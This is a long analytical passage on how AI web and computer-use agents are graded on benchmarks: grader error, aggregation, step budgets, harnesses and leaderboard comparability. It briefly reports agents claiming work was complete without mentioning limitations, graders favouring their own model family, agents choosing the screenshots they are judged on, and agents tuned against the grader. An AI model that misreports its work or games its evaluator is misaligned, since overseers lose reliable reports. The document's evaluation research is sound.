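Graders have since exceeded 70% precision. Xue and colleagues measured 82.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini on the same human labels, but this higher precision came with missed successes. People judged that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of its WebArena tasks, while WebJudge counted only 33.3% as completed.

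Errors like these can also change which agent appears better. On WebArena, people marked 42.3% of a GPT-4o agent's attempts as successful, compared with 33.3% for an agent running on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o grader marked 50.0% and 52.6% as successful, which put the Qwen agent slightly ahead.

### Testing other grading models and other agents

*iOSWorld*, the phone benchmark, offers the broadest evidence on rubric grading across model families. Its grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 86% accuracy and a kappa of 0.69 on single items, and 89% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 on overall verdicts for the 128 attempts.

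The developers then had five other models grade the same attempts by Opus 4.6.

| Grading model | Kappa with people, whole tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than its own small version did. It made only one false pass but 27 false fails, so it rejected more than half of the 52 attempts that people had passed. WebJudge also erred towards false fails when it switched to GPT-5.2. A more capable model therefore doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people, because it may apply the requirements more strictly than they do. With 128 attempts, most of the other differences in the table could be due to chance.

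The step-by-step version, which passes an item if any single screenshot seems to satisfy it, was too lenient. It passed 83% of the items on an average attempt, while people passed 70%, and its kappa on whole tasks fell to 0.61. Each extra screenshot gives the grader another chance to pass an item wrongly, so it could be even more lenient on Odysseys, where attempts can be twice as long.

Agreement also varied with the kind of item. The standard grader made no errors on 27 items about tapping or selecting. It disagreed with people on 15.1% of the 166 items about reporting an answer, and on 15.6% of a large mixed group that mostly depended on meaning. Consumer errands contain many of these harder items, such as whether a summary gives the right shipping time. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of whether agents' claims match what was on their screens, also found lower agreement when the evidence was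 an icon, a layout or an image instead of text.

Agreement was also lower for GPT-5.4 Mini (kappa 0.60) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.49) than for Opus 4.6 (0.77). The first two figures are very uncertain because each is based on only 32 attempts. A rough 95% interval for Gemini runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, which includes the Opus figure.

A grader might also favour agents built on its own model. In 2024, He and colleagues saw signs of this when Claude 3 Opus judged 61.6% of its own attempts successful, while two OpenAI models passed 52.8% and 55.4% of them. iOSWorld tested for the same bias by having Gemini 3 Flash regrade attempts by two OpenAI agents. Gemini passed about three percentage points more of them than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini did, although it was not more lenient overall, since it passed fewer of the Opus attempts. Favouritism therefore doesn't seem to have raised the OpenAI agents' scores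 here, though other pairs of models could behave differently.

### What causes false fails?

Scripts that check for an exact result wrongly fail many successful attempts. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the script accepted only the park's name. Lù and colleagues found that such scripts passed just 55.9% of the attempts that people had passed, though 83.8% of the scripts' passes agreed with the human labels. Even if 27% of the human passes were doubtful, as in the recheck, and the scripts had correctly rejected all of those, they would still have recognised only about 76% of the true successes.

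Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the checker had rejected a successful attempt. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was impossible or something in the environment had blocked it. Another five cases were unclear.

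| Benchmark | Failures examined | Checker wrong | Task broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

OSWorld's checkers missed valid solutions that their writers had not expected. One OSWorld task required a laptop's battery level, but the virtual machine had no battery information. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Language-model graders can accept unexpected solutions more easily than scripts can, but they can't fix blocked websites.

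The total of 15.3% is approximate, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0% based on 150 attempts. It also depends on who labels the attempts. Two language models labelled all 150, and two groups of people independently labelled 104, including every attempt on which the models disagreed. On these 104, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% by one model's labels to 20.2% by one human group's. For the remaining 46, Dong and colleagues used the label the two models agreed on.

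With screenshots, one model identified 14 checker errors and the other identified 10. Without them, they identified 8 and 6 respectively. If a benchmark published only a list of actions, many wrong verdicts would be impossible to correct.

#### Why checking only failures isn't enough

Dong and colleagues examined only attempts scored as failures, so they could not find false passes. If a checker passes an agent that bought the wrong product, the attempt counts as a success and never enters the sample. Correcting the errors found in such a sample can only raise the agent's score.

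Lù and colleagues' results imply that, averaged over four agents on WebArena, scripts judged about 26% of attempts successful, while human graders judged 38% successful. The scripts wrongly failed nearly 18% of all attempts and wrongly passed between 5% and 6%. Correcting only the wrong failures would raise the success rate to about 44%, which is too high because the wrongly passed attempts would still count as successes.

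In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) also reviewed only failures. They tested GPT-5.5 in four setups on 165 WebArena tasks. Reviewers found that 9 to 14 of the failures in each setup were actually successes, which raised its success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The checker had rejected correct answers in the wrong format, as well as some runs in which the agent completed the task but ended with an unexpected action.

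The review found that checker errors caused nearly all of an apparent decline in GPT-5.5's performance when it was allowed more steps. With a memory aid, the agent initially passed 49 tasks when it could take 15 steps and 43 when it could take 25. After the corrections, the totals were 58 and 57. False passes could still change this result, since nobody had reviewed the successes.

### Who tested the grader?

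Xue, He, Rosset, Jang and the iOSWorld developers all validated graders they had built themselves. Their figures may still be right, but developers choose which attempts to label, what counts as success and which version of the grader to report.

More recent benchmarks follow the same practice and often report higher agreement. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents adapt to a user's preferences, reports 95.7% agreement on single rubric items and a kappa of 0.89. Two people each labelled a different set of 50 attempts, so their agreement with each other is unknown. *EVIDENT* tested three grading models on 126 attempts and found kappas from 0.82 to 0.87.

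Some of these high figures come from easier judgements. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), the grader agreed with human annotators on 48 of 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.83. Most of the agents' answers were wrong, and both the grader and the annotators had an answer key, which doesn't exist for errands such as finding shoes to match a dress.

When other researchers tested WebVoyager's grader and WebJudge, both did worse than in their developers' own studies. Xue, Rosset and Jang each had a competing grader in the comparison, but they also used different agents and, in most cases, different tasks from the developers. Without a test that holds the agents and tasks constant, the lower results can't be attributed to bias by either the developers or the later researchers.

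Dong and colleagues' check is closer to neutral because they had no grader of their own in the comparison. Of the 150 failures they judged, 93 came from AgentRewardBench and had already been labelled by Lù and colleagues. Dong and colleagues found that the scripted checker was wrong on 22% of the WebArena failures and 13% of the VisualWebArena failures, while Lù and colleagues' published figures imply about 24% and 15%. With 23 attempts from each benchmark, such a close match is partly luck, but two teams with different annotators did reach similar conclusions. Both results concern scripted checkers, which are of little use for the open-ended tasks in Odysseys.

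## How do verdicts become a score, and why does the same model score differently?

In the April 2026 results for Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 had an averaged score of 68.9% and a perfect score of 44.5%, meaning it passed every rubric item on 44.5% of tasks. If it had a 68.9% chance of passing each item independently, it would pass every item on a six-item task only 11% of the time (0.689⁶). The actual rate was about four times higher, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

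Part of the reason is that some tasks are much harder than others. Jang and colleagues give these perfect scores by difficulty:

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |

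Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Opus 4.6 had an averaged score of 53.2% on the hard tasks, which implies about 88% on the rest. If items passed independently within each group and every task had six items, the overall perfect score would still be only about 22%, so items on the same task tend to fail together. For instance, an agent that runs out of steps before it creates a spreadsheet will fail every item about that spreadsheet. Opus 4.6 often failed this way, by collecting information until the attempt ended.

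The perfect score treats all 111 tasks that Opus 4.6 didn't finish alike, even though the model passed about 47% of the items on the 97 hard tasks and only about 20% on the 14 easy and medium ones (calculated from the published averages). The perfect score is also of little use for comparing weak agents on hard tasks. Qwen-3.5-9B's apparent lead over GPT-5.4 there is a single task, five against four.

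The averaged score doesn't show whether the user got a complete result. Half the result may be useful when the task is to plan a trip, but usually not when it is to compare two products.

The two scores can rank agents differently. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, the desktop benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At "high" effort, it fully completed 36.9% of tasks and had a partial score of 68.9%. At the next level up, it fully completed fewer tasks (33.3%) but had a higher partial score (73.1%). The benchmark has only 108 tasks, so chance could explain the reversal.

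### More than one way to average

An average score also depends on whether the researchers average over tasks or over items. If an agent passes all four items of the outfit errand but only three of twelve items on a longer task, its average over tasks is (100% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 62.5%. Its average over items is 7 ÷ 16 ≈ 44%, because the longer task counts three times as much.

Odysseys averages scores over tasks. *WebAnything* (2026), which describes a way to build training environments for web agents, reports averages over both tasks and rubric items for a model on the 45 easy Odysseys tasks. The model finished two tasks and scored 20.2% over tasks and 21.1% over items. This gap is small, but it would grow if an agent did much worse on tasks with long rubrics.

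Weights can also change the score. *MyPCBench* uses the Odysseys grader but gives important items more weight, so its average score measures something slightly different from that of Odysseys.

A score also depends on how many tasks are counted. Jang and colleagues report that the small model Qwen-3.5-4B completed 10.7% of tasks perfectly, which is impossible with 200 tasks. All its published figures fit 197 tasks, so three hard ones are probably missing. Leaving out three tasks hardly changes the score, but larger omissions do. The top WebVoyager entry on Steel's leaderboard passed 610 of 615 tasks, or 99.2%, although the benchmark has 643. Some of the other 28 may now be impossible, since tasks on live websites go stale. If all 28 counted as failures, the score would be 94.9%.

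### Trajectory efficiency

A user may prefer an agent that finishes in 30 steps to one that takes 100. Jang and colleagues therefore report trajectory efficiency:

trajectory efficiency = average over tasks of (share of items passed ÷ number of steps)

Suppose an agent passes every item of one task in 20 steps, and half the items of another in 100 steps. It earns 100% ÷ 20 = 5% per step on the first and 50% ÷ 100 = 0.5% per step on the second. Its trajectory efficiency is the average of the two, 2.75% per step.

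The quick task dominates this average. Dividing the total score by the total number of steps would instead give 150% ÷ 120 = 1.25%. The choice of method affects the published comparison, in which GPT-5.4 has an efficiency of 1.15% and Opus 4.6 has 1.06%. Dividing each model's average score by its average number of steps makes the two models almost equal, at 0.86% and 0.85%. GPT-5.4's lead therefore comes from how its score and steps are spread across tasks.

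The efficiency measure also favors agents that give up early. An agent that passes two of six items in 10 steps and then stops scores 3.3% per step, while one that passes all six in 80 steps scores 1.25%. GPT-5.4-mini finished only 10.5% of the tasks, but its efficiency of 1.12% is higher than that of Opus 4.6.

The most serious weakness of Odysseys' efficiency measure is that a step can contain any number of actions. GPT-5.4 sometimes takes as many as 24 actions in one step, and its average of 64 steps contains about 131 actions. Opus 4.6 takes one action per step and averages 81 steps, so it would be the more efficient model if actions were counted instead. MyPCBench counts each executed action as a step, so its efficiency figures aren't comparable with those of Odysseys.

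Batching actions saves the user time because each call to the model takes a while, but minutes and dollars measure such savings more directly than step counts do. In a test by Lu and colleagues on Online-Mind2Web, Claude Opus 4.7 needed fewer steps per task than GPT-5.4 (21.9 against 26.3) but cost more than twice as much ($6.09 against $2.37).

### Doubling the step budget

Jang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 with a limit of 200 steps instead of 100. Its perfect score rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, a gain almost three times as large as its 11-point lead over GPT-5.4.

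| Steps allowed | Perfect score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

The paper reports an increase from 86 to 153 tasks out of 200. But 86 tasks would be 43.0%, and the scores by difficulty add up to 89 tasks, or exactly 44.5%. The gain is therefore probably 64 tasks.

The score seems to jump by 9.5 points in the last 20 steps, probably in part because some agents had done everything but kept working. Of the 200 attempts, 29 reached the new limit. Jang and colleagues calculate that if all 29 had eventually succeeded, 19 more tasks would have counted as perfect, raising the perfect score to 86%. The other ten must already have passed every item when they reached the limit.

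More steps only help an agent that is making progress. On 76 hard tasks, Opus 4.6 finished about 10% within 100 steps and about 65% within 200. Qwen-3.5-9B finished one of the same tasks in the first 100 steps and no others in the next 100, when it mostly switched between tabs without making progress. The gap between the two models' scores on these tasks is therefore much larger with a 200-step limit than with a 100-step limit.

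Some of Opus 4.6's failures had little to do with the limit. In one task about clinical trials, it opened seven or eight useful tabs, then abandoned them and tried to fetch the data with a script. It never filled in the document and failed all seven items. In another, it used 140 steps to compare hotel prices for a birthday weekend in New York and never wrote the trip summary.

The step budget matters less on short tasks. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy on Online-Mind2Web reached about 82% in the first 50 steps and rose only three or four points in the next 50. On Odysseys, Opus 4.6 takes half an hour to run 100 steps, so a 200-step attempt would probably take about an hour and cost at least $5. A score of 76.5% is a fair measure of what the model can do, but few shoppers would wait that long for an agent to finish a shopping task.

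### Changing the harness

Webwright, the harness from Lu and colleagues, raised GPT-5.4's score on Odysseys from 33.5% to 60.1% with the same limit of 100 steps. The usual harness shows the model a screenshot and lets it click and type. Webwright gives the model a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer, and the model controls browsers by writing programs. An attempt goes like this:

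1. The model reads the task and the record so far, and writes a command.
2. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which may include text from a web page, an error message or a screenshot that the model requested.
3. The model corrects or extends its program and tries again. It can open several browsers at once and close them when it likes.
4. Every 20 steps, the harness condenses the history into a summary so that it doesn't outgrow the model's memory.
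5. To finish, the model must run a final script in a fresh folder, save logs and screenshots, and pass its own check of the result. If the check fails, it has to continue.

The harness could help this much for at least two reasons. One program can fill in a form, apply three filters and read forty prices in a single step, so the agent can do much more within 100 steps. The harness also makes it harder to stop too soon, which GPT-5.4 was particularly prone to do. On four of the seven tasks where it scored zero, GPT-5.4 had written a detailed plan and then quit after a few steps. With Webwright, its average number of steps rose from 64 to 76. Lu and colleagues didn't test the parts of the harness separately on Odysseys, so we don't know how much of the gain each part explains.

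The same lead author later helped build a successor with about three times as much code. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 77.5% with it, again with at most 100 steps. On hard tasks alone, the same model went from 3.7% (4 tasks) with screenshots and clicks to 69.7% (76 tasks) with the new harness. The reported average of 76.1 steps is identical to Webwright's. That is unlikely to be a coincidence when the two harnesses' scores differ by 17 points, so one figure may have been copied from the other.

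On Online-Mind2Web, CUAWright raised GPT-5.4's score only from 83.4% to 88.1%. The gain was small partly because the score was already high, and partly because short tasks give the agent fewer chances to save steps.

#### Who takes the screenshots?

The usual harness automatically saves a screenshot at every step, even when it shows the agent making a mistake. Webwright saves one only when the model triggers it. For the Online-Mind2Web runs, Lu and colleagues therefore instructed the agent to save screenshots at the critical points and log its actions, so that the benchmark's grader would have evidence to assess.

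The agent therefore chooses part of the evidence that the grader uses to judge it. This matters even when the agent is honest. If it misreads the request and thinks any green dress will do, it will save a picture of the dress but not of the filter it forgot to set. If it adds an unwanted warranty, it may see no reason to record that page. A final script that repeats only the successful actions would also leave a much tidier record than the exploration before it.

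The effect could also go in the other direction. A grader with ten well-chosen screenshots has less to search through than one with a hundred, and may make fewer mistakes. An agent that reads a price from a page's code and takes no screenshot could fail an item that it had satisfied. Without human labels for these runs, it isn't clear whether the agent's choice of screenshots raises or lowers the score.

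Odysseys has another problem, because many of its tasks ask the agent to leave pages open for the user. Lu and colleagues describe the browser as something the agent can launch, inspect and discard. If the script closed the browser, a screenshot might still show both the dress and the shoes, but the shopper would have no open pages to look at.

A test of office work avoids the question of evidence by checking the finished files. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which a program grades item by item. The best models scored 98% with only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of a browser, they scored two to three points higher at a half to a third of the cost. The harness made little difference to the score here, partly because there was almost no room for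 improvement. These models are also newer than GPT-5.4, and several lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

### Effort, luck and the choice of grader

Changing only a model's reasoning effort can nearly double its score. *Best model for browser agents* (2026), by Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, compares models on 180 long tasks on live websites. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 36.2 out of 100 at low effort and 69.2 at maximum effort. Each task cost about 1 cent and took 1.4 minutes at low effort, compared with 22 cents and 16.6 minutes at maximum. But the larger GPT-6 Sol scored lower at maximum effort (71.5) than at high effort (79.4).

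Even with identical settings, the same agent doesn't pass the same tasks every time. Zunic, in *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, describes how Browser Use ran GPT-5.5 five times on 106 tasks. It passed about 89 each time, but which tasks it passed changed:

- It passed 64 tasks in all five runs.
- It passed 40 tasks in some runs and failed them in others.
- It never passed the remaining two.

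A developer could therefore report 84% for a typical run, 98% for tasks passed at least once or 60% for tasks passed every time. The last figure matters most to someone who wants to rely on the agent. Two runs of the same agent could also easily differ by three or four points if the results of the 40 changeable tasks were independent, so a leaderboard lead of that size may be due to chance.

Zunic also had eleven models grade the same 104 finished attempts, changing nothing else. The strictest grader passed 62.5% of them and the most lenient passed 83.7%. The graders disagreed about 47 attempts. In one, the user wanted the follower count of a top contributor in a "recommended" online community. The list of recommended communities required a login, so the agent chose a different community and reported a top contributor's follower count from there. Five of the eleven graders accepted this.

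Pass-or-fail verdicts make such differences look larger. Zunic's team ran one grader four times on the same attempts while changing a setting that should have had no effect. The share of passes varied by 20 percentage points, but when the grader gave each attempt a score from 0 to 100, the average moved by only half a point. A small change in grading can flip a borderline attempt from fail to pass. For the same reason, the perfect score in Odysseys is more sensitive to such changes than the averaged score.

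### Where scores stand now

The highest Odysseys score in the table below is 88.0%, almost double the best result from April. All the figures are perfect scores. A dash means the detail wasn't reported with the score.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Step limit | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots and clicks | 100 | Odysseys grader | 44.5% |
| Around April | GPT-5.4 | Webwright | 100 | – | 60.1% |
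| September | UI-Venus-2-27B | – | – | Odysseys grader | 66.3% |
| October | GPT-5.4 | CUAWright | 100 | – | 77.5% |
| October | GPT-5.5 | CUAWright | 100 | – | 88.0% |
| December | MolmoWeb 2 (27B) | Screen-based | – | – | 46.0% |

UI-Venus-2-27B is small enough for a research group to run itself. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives it an averaged score of 80.4%. The report claims a lead of 21.8 points over the strongest competitor, but that competitor is Opus 4.6 with its April score of 44.5%.

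Wiggers (2026) announced MolmoWeb 2, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* on 2 December. The figures here come from the summary in Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), which also compares the largest model with Opus 4.6's score of 44.5%. Neither comparison shows how an open model would do against the best systems of late 2026. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so GPT-6.1 Sol or a model of similar strength might exceed 88.0%.

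The people who built a harness or model usually ran the test themselves. Jang, the first author of Odysseys, is also an author of the CUAWright paper, so a misunderstanding of the benchmark is less likely there. The only known human check of the Odysseys grader covers attempts by Opus 4.6 using screenshots and clicks. No other result in the table comes with a human review.

#### Online-Mind2Web

Scores on this older benchmark are higher, but the grader changes from one result to the next.

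| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Step limit | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in November | Browser Use's bu-max | Browser Use Cloud | – | The company's own | 97.0% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's own | – | Unpublished | 92.8% |
| Listed in November | Claude Opus 4.6 | ABP | – | – | 90.5% |
| October | GPT-5.5 | CUAWright | 100 | WebJudge | 89.4% |
| October | GPT-5.4 | CUAWright | 100 | WebJudge | 88.1% |
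| Around April | GPT-5.4 | Webwright | 100 | WebJudge | 86.7% |
| December | MolmoWeb 2 (27B) | Screen-based | – | GPT-6 Luna | 75.3% |
| December | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% |

Opus 4.6 appears twice, with scores 25 points apart. The harness, the grader and the date of the run may all have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did. Sources disagree even about the ABP harness, which scores 90.5% according to Steel.dev and 86% according to Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*.

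Müller, who runs Browser Use, says the company replaced WebJudge because a grader that relies on screenshots would treat items that never appear on screen as made up. Browser Use's agent can write code and extract thousands of such items. The new grader is also an agent and can investigate the attempt. The company ran all 300 tasks and published its results and judgements, which OpenAI didn't do for GPT-5.4.

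The change has a sound reason, but it makes the 97.0% hard to compare with scores from WebJudge. Browser Use also used its grader to improve the agent. Copies of Claude Code repeatedly changed the agent, tested it and kept the changes that scored well. A change can score well because it satisfies the grader, even if it doesn't help a user. Müller says that the team aligned the grader with human judges, kept some tasks out of the process and rejected changes that suited only particular tasks. These precautions reduce the risk that the agent was fitted to the tasks. The comparison with human judges would have to include attempts by the finished agent to rule out that it was fitted to the grader.

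None of the scores in the table is known to rest on human verdicts, unlike the 61% that Operator achieved in 2025.

#### ClawBench and newer tests

ClawBench, whose tasks include purchases and bookings, still looks difficult. In mid-November 2026, Steel.dev's top three models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33.3%), GLM-5 (24.2%) and Gemini 3 Flash (19.0%). Steel.dev's summary doesn't include the harness or step limit. The benchmark's own protocol also uses Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, so the leading model judged its own attempts, and the benchmark's developers checked only some of its failures by hand.

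All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The same site already lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0. A current model could score much higher on ClawBench than the 33.3% that Sonnet 4.6 achieved.

Browser Use's 180-task test does include recent models. On 29 October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with 81.3 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 75.0. These are average scores from a weighted rubric, graded by GPT-5.6 Luna with no accompanying human review. The models ran in a harness called BrowserCode. The tasks and scoring differ from those in Odysseys, so the 81.3 doesn't mean that GPT-6.1 Sol would do worse on Odysseys than GPT-5.5 did.

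A ranking can lose its meaning when different graders score the agents. Browser Use's *Benchmarks* page compares shopping agents on 500 online stores. The company's own agent completed 91.8% of the stores, OpenAI's Dot 72.6% and Meta's Muse 61.2%, but the page labels the Muse score "self-graded" and notes that the graders differ. Self-grading is a weak basis for a score. In Artificial Analysis's office test, agents reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points.

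### What a reported score should state

Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards, rebuilt* warns that entries for a single benchmark can differ in their grader, harness, number of attempts, tools and level of verification. To be comparable with another, a score needs to come with:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort
- the harness, including whether the agent could run code and how many actions fit into one step
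- the step budget, with the average time and cost per task
- the dates of the runs and the version of the tasks
- the number of tasks, with a reason for each one left out
- the type of score (averaged or perfect), any weights, and whether the average is over tasks or items
- the number of attempts per task and how the developers combined them
- the grader's model and instructions, the evidence it received and who chose the screenshots
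- the number of attempts that people reviewed, how the developers selected them and whether the reviewers had seen the grader's verdict
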